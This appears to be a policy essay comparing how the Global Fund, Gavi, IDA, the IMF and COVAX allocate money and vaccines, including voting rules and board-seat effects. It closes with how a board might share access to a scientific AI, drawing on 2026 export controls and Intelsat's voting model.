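The Global Fund tells each country its allocation by letter. South Africa's letter allocates up to $402,982,744 for HIV, tuberculosis and health systems (Global Fund, 2026). Each country then submits a request explaining how it would use the money. The Technical Review Panel, a pool of independent experts, judges whether the plan is sound and advises the board, but it cannot approve a grant itself.

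Fewer requests now go through this review. The Global Fund's *Revised Terms of Reference of the Technical Review Panel* (2025) proposed that countries with small programmes, which together receive about 5 per cent of the money, should have a review only if they or the staff ask for one. Some larger programmes with good results can continue with a partial review or none. The pool of experts has shrunk from 161 to 113, and members may serve for six years instead of four.

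Staff argued that they and their partners had become better at spotting problems early, and that a full review requires a lot of work from applicants. Both points are reasonable, and the panel can still comment on unreviewed grants when an internal committee considers them. But a country that disagrees with the staff about its plan now has to ask for an outside opinion that it used to get automatically.

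The Strategy Committee chooses the panel's members after a public call for applications. The Global Fund's *Call for applications* (2022) asked for at least ten years' experience and sought a membership that reflected the nationalities and regions of implementing countries. The Global Fund's *Members* page names the experts and links to their CVs, but there seems to be no published count by nationality, so it is hard to tell how far the Fund has succeeded. The two vice-chairs listed there work for organisations in Kenya and Japan. All members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

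Gavi's equivalent is the Independent Review Committee, which examines countries' applications for all types of new support. Rose Leke, a Cameroonian immunologist and emeritus professor at the University of Yaoundé, has chaired it, according to Bizcommunity's *Gavi appoints Rose Leke as IRC chair*. Like Gavi's unaffiliated board members, the committee's experts do not represent any government.

### When silence counts as approval

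The Global Fund's board can approve a motion without anyone voting for it. Under the no-objection procedure in its bylaws, a motion passes unless a set number of members object, and that number depends on what the motion proposes. Four objections from either voting group, donors or implementers, stop a motion to fund a grant, but stopping a motion not to fund one takes four objections from each group.

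| Who objects | Motion to fund | Motion not to fund |
|---|---|---|
| 3 donors and 3 implementers | Passes | Passes |
| 4 donors | Fails | Passes |
| 4 implementers | Fails | Passes |
| 3 donors and all 10 implementers | Fails | Passes |
| 4 donors and 4 implementers | Fails | Fails |

Four members can therefore stop a grant, but overturning a refusal takes eight, four from each group. A refusal can stand even if 13 of the board's 20 members object to it. In an ordinary vote, which requires two thirds of each group, four implementers alone could defeat the same refusal.

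Even eight objections would only defeat the motion to refuse the grant. The board would still have to pass a motion to fund it, and four members of either group could block that motion.

The bylaws include no reason for making refusals so much harder to overturn. The rule is probably meant to stop implementers from trading support for each other's rejected applications. It formally treats both groups alike, since donors cannot overturn a refusal alone either, but the implementers lose the money. The rule mattered more before 2014, when the Fund took applications in rounds. Countries now know their allocation before they apply, so outright refusals are probably less common.

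Under this procedure, a member's silence also helps a motion pass, whereas abstaining in an ordinary vote counts against it. If the board has given proper notice, the bylaws count even a member who never opened the email as having taken part. This keeps routine business moving, but it is harder on a member who must consult 22 governments and find three allies before the deadline.

### Rewarding good government at the World Bank

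IDA gives much more weight to how well a country is run. It distributes $58.1 billion of its current $100 billion three-year round through a performance-based formula, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026). The formula uses each country's population, income per person and performance rating. Every country also gets a base amount, which helps small states.

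For the rating, the Bank scores countries from 1 to 6 on 16 criteria in four clusters: economic management, structural policies, social inclusion, and public sector management and institutions. The last of these is the governance cluster. The Bank also scores how well its own projects in the country are going. The World Bank's *IDA Country Performance Ratings* gives the weights:

rating = 0.24 × first three clusters + 0.68 × governance + 0.08 × projects

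The governance cluster counts for nearly three times as much as the other three combined. If two countries have the same population, income and project score, a gap between their governance scores therefore affects their allocations more than an equal gap in the other three clusters would.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| First three clusters | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Governance | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Projects | 3.5 | 3.5 |
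| Rating | 3.28 | 3.72 |

Country X does better in three of the four clusters, but Country Y's rating is 13 per cent higher. The formula raises the rating to a power, which widens the gap. With a power of three, Country Y would get 46 per cent more money than Country X, leaving aside the base amount.

In practice, countries' ratings have had a large effect on their funding. In the IDA15 funding round, the best-rated fifth of countries received about 2.7 times as much per person as the worst-rated fifth, up from 2.3 times in the previous round.

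The Bank reasons that aid does more good where policies and institutions are sound. The evaluators cite a 2000 study by Burnside and Dollar, which found that aid raised growth only in countries with good economic policies. They also cite a 2009 evaluation, which found that countries with higher ratings and larger allocations per person saw greater improvements in development. The 2009 finding is weaker support than it seems, since a well-run country might have improved anyway.

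The obvious objection is that the people who most need help often live in badly governed countries and did not choose the governance score. IDA has responded mostly by adding money outside the formula. A separate envelope for countries facing conflict and fragility now holds $8.8 billion. In the two previous rounds, such top-ups averaged 37 per cent of the recipients' IDA commitments. The envelope and special funds for crises, refugees and other purposes have together reduced the formula's share of IDA's money from 91.5 per cent in IDA15 to 58.1 per cent.

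The evaluators plan to check whether the money reaches countries with better performance and greater need. They will not be able to fully test the main argument for the formula, which is that distributing money this way produces more development.

The Global Fund's formula doesn't include a governance score, so a poor country with weak institutions and a lot of malaria does well under it and badly under IDA's formula. However, the Global Fund's staff may consider past performance when they make final adjustments.

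### Whether delegation removes the politics

A formula saves the board from arguing about each country in turn, but someone still has to choose the formula, and members know roughly how each version would affect them. Before the vote in November 2024, the Global Fund's board paper showed the expected effects by income group and constituency region at four levels of funding, so members could see how much their region stood to lose.

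*Allocation on a Budget*, Kamat's analysis for Aidspan, reports that some constituencies at that meeting had lost patience with the "inertia" over moving money to tuberculosis. Others objected to the new income weights because they understood that the change requested at the July retreat was to apply only if fundraising went badly. Upper-middle-income countries feared that cuts would undo earlier progress.

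Some members of the Strategy Committee had already asked for an even steeper income curve, which staff advised against because a few upper-middle-income countries with heavy disease burdens would have faced cuts they could not absorb. Others wanted the new curve to apply only when $13.1 billion or less was available, but with two curves, some countries would have received less money when the total was larger. That objection is technically sound, but it does not settle how much weight a poor country's need should get relative to a less poor country's.

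The same is true of the measures of disease. Tuberculosis kills more people in the countries the Fund supports than HIV or malaria does, yet it gets less than a fifth of the money. Allocating money by deaths would be unfair to HIV programmes, because keeping people with HIV alive means paying for their medicines every year. For malaria, the formula mostly uses figures from 2000–2004, before large control programmes began. Countries that have since reduced malaria therefore do not lose money, but those where it has worsened depend on an exception, which currently covers five countries. An independent evaluation concluded that no single measure works for all three diseases, so dividing the money between them requires judgement.

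Staff estimates can also settle political questions. The board's $12 billion threshold for shifting money towards tuberculosis and malaria was based largely on the estimated cost of essential HIV services. Constituencies asked how staff had calculated that cost and why they assumed that countries were already spending all of the money well. The committee had rejected an $11 billion threshold, which would have made no difference because the total turned out to be even lower.

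One of the committee's five principles for the disease split was that changes should support fundraising. This is sensible for an organisation that depends on pledges, but it means that the formula reflects what donors will pay for as well as where people are ill.

Djoko Kamgain (2026) argues that the allocations were "politically shaped", citing sharper cuts for India, Guatemala and South Africa. None of these is a low-income country, so the new income weights probably explain part of the difference. If so, the political choice was how steep to make the curve, which members had decided 17 months before the letters went out.

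### What boards keep for themselves

Under the Global Fund's bylaws, the board keeps every power it has not expressly delegated. In practice, it still decides the strategy, eligibility rules and overall budget, and appoints the executive director and inspector general. Gavi's board similarly decides its strategy and which countries are eligible. At IDA, donors and borrowers revise the allocation rules when they negotiate each new round of funding, and the World Bank's executive directors still approve the projects.

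The size of a decision does not always determine who makes it. The Global Fund's register of decisions shows that its board had to approve moving $30 million into an emergency fund because the sum exceeded what the board had delegated. In May 2025, with donors' payments in doubt, board members discussed how to cut grants that countries were already using. Apart from procedural matters, they voted only on new terms for the Technical Review Panel at that meeting, according to GFAN (2025). The Fund later took back $1.43 billion, more than a tenth of what it had allocated, as Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations* reports. Its allocation letters for 2026–2028 now include a clause that allows it to do so again.

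## Whether board seats change allocations and keep members committed

A developing country that serves on the World Bank's board can expect more than twice as much money from the IBRD, the Bank's main lending arm, as one that does not. Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, put the average gain at $60 million. Countries that aren't serving still have a director who casts their votes, usually someone from another country in their constituency.

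### What a seat at the World Bank brings

The gain from a board seat was larger in years when many countries wanted IBRD loans, particularly for countries in the most influential seats. Kaja and Werker think informal rules and habits in the boardroom explain the gain better than votes do. That is plausible, since most developing countries' directors have few votes and the board seldom counts them.

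The comparison could mislead if governments that already plan to borrow more also try harder to win a seat. *The costs of favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen and colleagues, 2010) summarises the checks on this. The result holds after excluding countries that never served, and after excluding seats that do not really rotate. Lending also falls sharply once a country's term ends, so lasting traits such as size cannot explain all of the extra lending. But much the same pattern would appear if a government sought a seat because it expected to need money soon.

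Kaja and Werker found no significant gain from board membership at IDA, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Before 1989, countries on the board received more from IDA than other eligible countries, but this advantage disappeared as the staff's ratings of each country's policies came to count for more in the allocation. Serving on the board does not seem to have raised a country's rating either, which suggests that directors did not start influencing the ratings instead of the allocations.

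The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because the Cold War ended in the same years, which changed donors' reasons for favouring particular governments, and the Bank was changing in other ways too. Still, it is good evidence that a formula can remove the private advantage of holding a seat. Removing that advantage protects the 20 other countries that share the seat, though the country that holds it loses out.

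### Rotating African seats at the IMF

The IMF allows a cleaner comparison because two of its African constituencies rotate their board seat among member countries in an order set long in advance, so a government can hardly time its turn to coincide with a crisis. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, uses this rotation to compare members of the two constituencies between 1980 and 2019. A country counts as represented in a given year if the director or an alternate is one of its nationals.

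Represented countries had about four more loan conditions a year than the others, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A condition is a reform that a government promises in return for the loan. The estimate comes from 1,637 observations, each covering one country in one year.

Luongo argues that governments wanted the extra conditions. A government can blame the IMF for an unpopular reform it already planned, and it can use other conditions to make a programme more popular. The increase was largest, at about 0.5 standard deviations, for conditions on poverty, the environment and public institutions, which tend to please voters. Conditions on labour, such as wage limits and pension changes, rose by about 0.25 standard deviations. Such conditions can weaken trade unions that might otherwise organise protests.

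Conditions that the United States traditionally favours, such as privatisation and freer trade, also rose by about 0.25, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Luongo counts that as evidence against the rival explanation that powerful members impose conditions on represented countries, but the evidence is weak because the estimate is about as large as the one for labour conditions. The study is also limited because the rotation is not perfectly regular, with some countries seeming never to get a turn, and because the data leave out the IMF's cheaper loans, which matter most to its poorest members.

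An earlier version of the paper, which Luongo circulated in January 2025, found only inconsistent evidence that a seat made a country more likely to get a programme at all. But it reported that leaders who entered a programme while their country was represented were more popular afterwards and did better in elections. If that is right, governments benefit from a seat, but workers whose pensions are cut may not.

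Some descriptive evidence shows how the influence might work. An executive director took part in 10 of the 19 loan negotiations with African countries that had a national on the board, but in only 34 of the 196 with those that did not. African directors also spoke for nearly twice as long when the board discussed their own country. Edwin Mtei, a former Tanzanian finance minister who represented the mainly English-speaking group, recalled in his memoirs that arranging a programme for Tanzania preoccupied him until the IMF agreed to it, after which he could do the rest of his job with fewer "parochial or nationalist distractions".

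Two further studies reached similar conclusions. Malan (2018), in *Does being an IMF executive board member (Re)pay?*, used data on 99 countries from 1984 to 2014 and found that countries on the board received larger loans, but had no fixed rotation of seats to help rule out other explanations. Arias, Clark and Kaya (2025), in *Power By Proxy*, analysed 52,551 internal IMF documents from 1987 to 2017 and found that states, even otherwise weak ones, advance their preferences more effectively when they lead a group of countries.

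### What Security Council members receive

The ten elected members of the UN Security Council make a useful comparison because their seats have nothing to do with development. They serve two-year terms and vote on sanctions and the use of force. If they receive extra loans, a better chance to explain their needs is unlikely to be the reason.

*Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. It found that temporary members of the UN Security Council received 10 to 25 per cent more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. *Global Horse Trading* (2008), by the same three economists, covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. It found that temporary members were more likely to have an IMF loan programme, and some evidence that their programmes had fewer conditions.

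Later work also considered how each member voted on every Security Council proposal from 1946 to 2015, about 2,500 in all. Temporary members that voted with the United States received more American aid and larger loans from the IMF and the World Bank, and those that voted against it received neither increase. The United States tended to reward close allies with bilateral aid and less friendly governments with multilateral loans, which are easier to defend at home. Averaging over all temporary members would partly hide the effect of voting, which may be why the earlier studies found no effect on loan size.

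### A fair hearing or a favour

Extra money for a country with a seat on the lender's own board is harder to interpret. A director from Malawi knows things about Malawi that the staff may have missed, so the money could correct past neglect. The other directors may also be approving it as a favour to a colleague, expecting one in return.

Dreher, Klasen and colleagues looked for signs of favours in the Bank's quality ratings of more than 8,000 completed projects, about 73 per cent of which were rated satisfactory. Projects approved while the recipient country sat on the Bank's board did no worse than others. Those approved for Security Council members did worse only if the country was economically vulnerable, for example because much of its debt was short-term.

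This makes outright waste unlikely, but the test could miss a considerable drop in project quality. The Bank's own staff wrote most of the ratings, and its evaluation department audited about 35 per cent of the projects directly. Only about a tenth of the projects that begin during a Security Council term are likely to be extra projects approved for political reasons. If those succeeded 63 per cent of the time instead of 73, the average for members would fall by one percentage point. Equal ratings also don't show whether another country needed the money more.

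The evidence of favours is clearer at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. Dreher, Lang and Richert (2017) examined more than 3,000 of its projects from 1995 to 2015 and argue that some governments on the board can steer loans towards their own countries' companies. The gains often go to shareholders in rich countries, although most of the projects are in middle-income countries.

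On balance, the evidence suggests that a board seat helps a country more through insider influence than by drawing attention to neglected needs. The gain fades when the country leaves the board, but it should last if it came mainly from staff learning about needs they had overlooked. The gain is also largest when demand for loans is highest and other borrowers are most likely to go without.

Luongo compares African countries that have a national on the board with those that do not. This can show that the country holding the seat gains, but not whether the whole region would gain from another seat, which is the question raised by the campaign for more African seats. A third seat would give each country its turn sooner, and this may account for most of the seat's effect on loans. Any effect on general policy, such as lending limits, would reach all African members equally, so a comparison among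 them could not detect it.

All this evidence concerns lenders. The earlier studies of board seats that Luongo cites cover the IMF, the World Bank and the European Investment Bank, not Gavi or the Global Fund. Seats at Gavi and the Global Fund probably bring less private gain, because formulas set most of the Global Fund's country allocations, as they do at IDA. A seat there should matter more for the choice of formula. Some of the Global Fund's constituencies rotate their seat, so researchers could test for private gains much as Luongo did. They would need to look mainly at the adjustments that staff make by judgement, because joining the board does not change a country's disease burden.

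### Whether fair procedures win acceptance

A seat may also have value beyond money if people accept decisions more readily when they think the procedure is fair. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested this in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, using a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. In such an experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different descriptions of an organisation and ask how much confidence they have in it, so differences in the answers can be attributed to the descriptions.

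Both procedure and performance, which Scharpf calls input and output legitimacy, affected people's confidence. This was true of democratic qualities (such as who takes part), technocratic qualities (such as expertise) and fairness. More of these qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security bodies, and fewest mattered for climate bodies. The value of a fair procedure evidently depends on the subject, which makes it slightly harder to generalise to a new kind of board.

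Parallel surveys have asked citizens and elites (people in leading positions in politics, the civil service, business and other fields) about existing organisations. The more satisfied elites were with how democratic, effective and fair an organisation was, the more legitimate they considered it. This link is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an official who already likes the World Bank may rate its procedures favourably for that reason.

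The surveys covered few poorer countries. They took place in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Three of these are clearly middle-income countries with long experience of the IMF and the World Bank, but none is low-income. A finance official in Manila may well think differently from one in Niamey, whose government depends far more on outside money and has fewer alternative sources.

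People may also express confidence in an organisation without being willing to accept its decisions. The experiment's respondents risked nothing by their answers, whereas a health minister who accepts a smaller allocation may have to close clinics. Respondents also did not compare a board on which their country holds a twentieth of a vote with one on which it holds a fifth, which is closer to the choice that designers face. The research supports treating fair procedure as one source of acceptance, but it cannot be used to estimate how much acceptance a given number of seats would produce.

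### Donors who control the money instead of the votes

Rich countries have their own conditions for staying. In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, Graham and Serdaru (2020) argue that these countries want control in proportion to what they pay, and get it mainly through weighted voting or earmarking. Earmarking means giving money on condition that the organisation spends it on a particular purpose or place. Donors that cannot get weighted voting seek to earmark their money instead.

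Whether an institution adopts weighted votes or permits earmarking depends on what its members regard as normal. Development banks treat members as shareholders, so weighted votes seem natural. In the UN system, states are formally equal, and open demands for weighted votes meet strong resistance. Rules that permit earmarking are less conspicuous. They keep seats equal but reduce how much money board members can allocate.

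Graham and Serdaru tested the argument on climate funds. As they predicted, funds attached to development banks had weighted voting, while wealthy states pursued permissive earmarking rules at funds within the UN system. But they compared different funds and did not track whether a donor changed how it gave after losing votes in one. Bank-attached funds also differ from UN funds in other ways, including who staffs them and what they finance.

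Earmarks do not always change where the money goes. Suppose a board with $1 billion would have spent $300 million on East Africa. If a donor restricts $200 million of its gift to East Africa, the board can add $100 million of unrestricted money, and the region still gets $300 million. The earmark changes the allocation only if it exceeds $300 million or is for a purpose the board would not have funded. A small donor with typical priorities therefore gains little from earmarking, but a large donor, or several with the same priorities, can control part of the budget.

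Earmarked contributions seem to be a modest problem at the Global Fund, where they make up about 4 per cent of pledges for the current cycle and the board controls most of the money. At the Green Climate Fund, a policy allowing earmarking by region or sector needs consensus, so developing countries can block both weighted voting and earmarking as a substitute for it. They cannot stop a donor from contributing less, however, and the United States used that threat successfully at Gavi.

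Borrowers can also threaten to leave, and sometimes this works. Carnegie and Clark (2020) studied World Bank reforms between 1944 and 2018 and found that, in normal times, the reforms tended to reward allies of the major shareholders. When the Bank was performing badly, other countries won concessions, apparently because the shareholders feared that these countries would rebel or go elsewhere. A poor country's threat is therefore most effective when it has another lender to turn to and the organisation already looks weak.

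### COVAX and the race for vaccines

Exit by members mattered most at COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines. CEPI, Gavi and WHO launched it in April 2020, before any vaccine existed, and UNICEF handled much of the delivery. They aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021.

Countries took part in COVAX on two sets of terms. Richer countries paid for their own doses and could reserve enough for up to half their populations, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccine delivery by the COVAX initiative* by the consultancy Itad, which reviewed the scheme for Gavi. Another 92 countries, nearly all low- or lower-middle-income, received doses through the Advance Market Commitment (AMC), which donors financed. Pooling demand was meant to give manufacturers a reason to expand production early and to spread the risk that a particular vaccine would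 fail.

The two groups also had separate governing bodies. The self-financing countries formed a Shareholders Council, which Gavi's *COVAX Facility convenes first meeting of COVAX Shareholders Council* (2020) describes as a key component of the scheme's governance. The 92 others met in an AMC Engagement Group. Both bodies were advisory, while Gavi administered the scheme and its board made the final decisions. Poorer countries therefore had votes only through the five of the board's 27 seats that were held by implementing countries. Many of the 92 did not qualify for Gavi's ordinary support and were not represented by even those five seats.

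WHO wrote the allocation rule. Each participating country was to receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20 per cent of its people, which would roughly cover health workers, the old and the sick. After that, countries facing a greater threat from the virus, or with weaker health systems, would get priority. Staff from WHO and Gavi calculated each round's allocation, and a panel of independent experts, the Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group, checked it.

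The first stage did not account for vaccines that a country had bought elsewhere. If six million doses arrived for two countries, one of ten million people and the other of fifty million, the first got one million and the second five million, even if the first already had plenty. In 2021 Britain received about half a million doses from COVAX and Canada almost a million, although both had large contracts of their own. COVAX did not reserve a round for countries with few other supplies until that October.

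Those contracts did far more damage than the rule. By mid-November 2020, governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses directly from manufacturers. Just over half were for high-income countries, which have about 14 per cent of the world's people. TNI (2021), a research institute critical of the scheme, notes that many wealthy countries could afford to sign with firms whose vaccines might still fail their trials, with COVAX as an additional option. COVAX had to raise money first, and it reached the manufacturers later and with less cash.

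COVAX, which relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, suffered a second setback in the spring of 2021, when infections surged in India and the government stopped most vaccine exports until November.

| Date | Doses COVAX had delivered |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2021 | 600,000, all to Ghana |
| 8 April 2021 | 38 million |
| 8 September 2021 | 240 million |
| End of 2021 | about 960 million |
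| 15 September 2022 | 1.72 billion |
| End of 2023 | almost 2 billion |

About three quarters of the 2021 doses arrived in the last four months of the year. Itad reports that low- and middle-income countries received 833 million doses in 2021, which it describes as very close to the target of 950 million. That is a fair, if generous, description of an annual total that fell 12 per cent short. But for a nurse in Kampala who worked unvaccinated through the wave of mid-2021, when doses arrived mattered more than how many arrived that year. COVAX had supplied 146 countries by the time it ended, but supply had stopped being the main constraint in 2022, when demand was already starting to wane.

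Poorer countries also sought vaccines outside COVAX in case it fell short. In March 2021 the African Union's purchasing body ordered 220 million doses directly from Johnson & Johnson, with an option on 180 million more. COVAX was meant to pool the world's demand, but by then it was one buyer among many, and both richer and poorer members had good reason not to depend on it.

### What more seats could have changed

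With more votes, the 92 AMC countries could have changed the allocation rule. Their governments had good reason to object to doses going to Canada, and with a blocking minority they could have insisted that the rule count each country's existing supplies from the start. The gain would have been small, because Britain and Canada together received about 1.5 million doses, less than 0.2 per cent of the year's deliveries. Some other self-financing countries had fewer doses of their own and a much better claim than Britain or Canada.

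A stronger voice for developing countries might have done more for delivery. Vaccines are of little use to a country that hears of a shipment too late to prepare or lacks freezers and staff, and the officials who run vaccination campaigns know these problems best. An external review of the wider pandemic programme to which COVAX belonged offers some support. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* reports that almost two thirds of respondents did not want the programme's operating model copied. They cited "limited meaningful engagement" of low- and middle-income countries and too little attention to delivery. The same respondents gave COVAX 7.5 out of 10 for improving access in the AMC countries, the survey's highest rating, so they judged its results separately from its methods. WHO's *Evaluation of the COVAX Facility, COVAX Advance Market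 Commitment (AMC)* (2026) also emphasises inclusive design and early involvement of countries.

Changing who held seats on Gavi's board would not have increased the vaccine supply in early 2021 or reopened India's exports. The board also could not cancel a contract between a manufacturer and a rich government. It might have signed its own contracts sooner if it had had the money. In its response to the 2023 review, Gavi agreed that a future scheme needs funds that are available at the very start of an outbreak and that it can afford to lose. Implementing countries would surely have voted for such funds, but donors had to provide them. Nunes (2025), in *I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised*, also blames the patent rules that limited who could manufacture vaccines, which only governments and the World Trade Organization could change.

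A rule against buying outside the scheme is the harder case. If rich countries had promised to get all their early doses through COVAX, the population rule would have applied to most of the world's supply. Poorer countries with enough votes could have made that promise a condition of membership. But the rich countries had not yet joined when the organisers wrote the terms, and they could sign with manufacturers either way. A strict condition would probably have kept out many of them and the money they paid in. The organisers let participants buy elsewhere, which kept the membership wide but left COVAX at the back of the queue for doses.

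## What changes when the scarce resource is a scientific AI

COVAX could not deliver vaccines that manufacturers had sold to others or that India had stopped exporting. A board allocating access to a scientific AI, a system that answers scientific questions and pursues no goals of its own, would also face the risk that the supplier would cut countries off after they had come to rely on it. In other ways, an AI would be easier to share than money or vaccines.

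| | Money | Vaccines | Scientific AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the supply | Donors, mostly before they pay | Manufacturers and exporting governments, before delivery | The company or its host government, at any time |
| What limits the supply | Pledges | Factory output | Computing capacity, mainly for hard questions |
| When requests arrive | Every few years for most grants | In rounds, as doses arrive | All day, every day |
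| Whether recipients can share it | Each dollar pays for one thing | Each dose goes to one person | Any number of countries can use an answer |
| Main danger | Theft or waste | Spoiled doses | Some answers could help people make weapons |
| What else a country needs | Staff who can spend it well | Freezers and health workers | Scientists, data, laboratories and factories |

### Computing time and copies

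A board allocating computing time on a scientific AI would mostly have to ration long jobs. A short question might occupy a machine for seconds, while a search through a million compounds for one that kills a resistant parasite could take many machines for days. If extra computing power makes answers more accurate, users with important questions will want as much as they can get.

Capacity also becomes cheaper. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. The estimates are old and do not cover the cost of running a model, but they suggest that the newest system will be the scarce one. A country shut out of it would mainly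 lose time, as the countries waiting for COVAX vaccines did, and in an epidemic that delay can do great harm.

A widely used AI might get thousands of requests a day, so no board could vote on each one. Even approval by email, which Gavi uses, would be too slow for a ministry facing an outbreak. The board could set shares and priorities, but staff or software would have to apply them.

The ability to copy an AI's answers matters most for poor countries. If 40 health ministries have the same question about drug-resistant malaria, and each answer takes 100 hours of machine time, answering once and publishing the result saves 3,900 hours. A small country could therefore gain more from a rule requiring publication, or from a say in which questions come first, than from a larger share of machine time. Some answers are less useful elsewhere, because parasites and health systems differ between regions.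 A company that asks about its own cancer drug will also want to keep the answer secret, at least until it has a patent.

### What a country needs in order to use an answer

After an AI estimates that a compound has a 70 per cent chance of working, chemists still have to make the compound, hospitals have to test it, a regulator has to judge the results and a factory has to produce the drug before it can treat patients. Ho and colleagues warn that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone", and that overcoming them would probably take substantial resources. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) also considers what, besides technical capability, helps or hinders the use of AI in poorer countries.

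Many governments cannot afford to fill these gaps quickly. Grigorian points out in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves them little room for costly AI industrial policies, though they can still improve governance and help businesses adopt the technology. Equal access to a scientific AI would probably do more for Brazil or India, which have large research systems and drug industries, than for Niger. COVAX had a similar problem in countries without enough freezers and staff, but training a vaccinator takes much less time than building a laboratory.

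### Who decides now

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to order Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic may have had no quick way to check its users' nationality. Access returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

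The order did not single out poor countries. Bracy, writing for an association of privacy professionals, reported that policymakers in the European Union reacted quickly. Rich allies had no more power than anyone else to stop the order, though they could more easily pay for an alternative.

Two weeks later OpenAI, a rival American company, confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the US government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this decision to pressure from the administration. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The paper lists several questions that the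 secrecy leaves open, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company might not be free to sign a supply agreement with an international board.

Companies also restrict access themselves. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

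The same few parties decide what happens to dangerous answers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

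The companies do not always keep such findings secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how a model had helped its researchers weaken one digital signature scheme and attack a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but the December weaknesses concern cryptography that people rely on now, so withholding the methods is easy to defend. However, banks and ministries everywhere depend on that cryptography, and two companies and one government largely decided what everyone else would learn. Other countries can follow the American advice to move to newer standards, but they cannot check for themselves how urgent the move is.

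A board with LMIC members could have asked for a confidential briefing or for help with the cost of switching, but more people would also have known the secret. Most vaccine decisions do not involve this trade-off between representation and secrecy.

### What developing countries asked for in 2026

Developing countries' representatives spent the year asking for both access and a part in making the rules. In *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, Chen (2026) reports that delegates at a July conference in Shanghai warned that a fragmented AI industry could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies. The Straits Times commentary *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) argued that what matters to the region is whether the technology is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible. The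 June order had shown that continuous availability and political access could disappear in a day.

At the UN in February, Uruguay called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries' "fair inclusion" in shaping how the world governs AI. It was speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. China wanted more attention to building countries' capacity, and Iran said developing countries' voices must be heard. The UN's summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, records no speaker asking for a particular share of votes or computing time.

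### A Gavi for AI

The closest proposal to an allocation board for AI is Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies. It would buy access to AI systems from leading developers, or pay for new ones, and supply them to people the market serves badly. It could charge poorer users less and fund the education and infrastructure they need.

Ho and colleagues cite Gavi and the Global Fund as models, but say more about what the Collaborative would do than about who would sit on its board. The choice of model matters because LMICs would have a veto under the Global Fund's structure but only a guaranteed hearing under Gavi's.

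More speculatively, the Collaborative could offer its technology as a reward to countries that accept international rules on AI, such as limits on military uses. A poor country might then lose a medical tool in a dispute about something else. It would have good reason to want a vote on those rules as well as on how to share the technology.

### Votes modelled on Intelsat

The research group Forethought prefers another model, Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 and based votes on each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the vote. Members that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent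 between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so European members could delay a launch but not block it permanently. The Global Fund's falling thresholds for choosing an executive director have much the same effect.

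Developing countries had few votes at Intelsat, but they got the service. The network covered every continent by 1969, and a rule against price discrimination later kept prices in poorer countries well below what they would otherwise have been. The United States supported this because it wanted to win developing countries over from the Soviet Union and expected a private monopoly to serve only rich countries. When the Cold War ended and competitors appeared, rich members lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

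Intelsat's founders had also agreed to replace their first treaty with a permanent one. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, moved votes away from the United States, the largest holder, by capping its share at 40 per cent. They also gave each country one vote in an assembly. Intelsat's members had to negotiate a new agreement, whereas an IMF quota review can end without any change.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. AGI is much broader than a scientific AI, but the voting rules could work for either. Votes would be allocated according to equity in the project.

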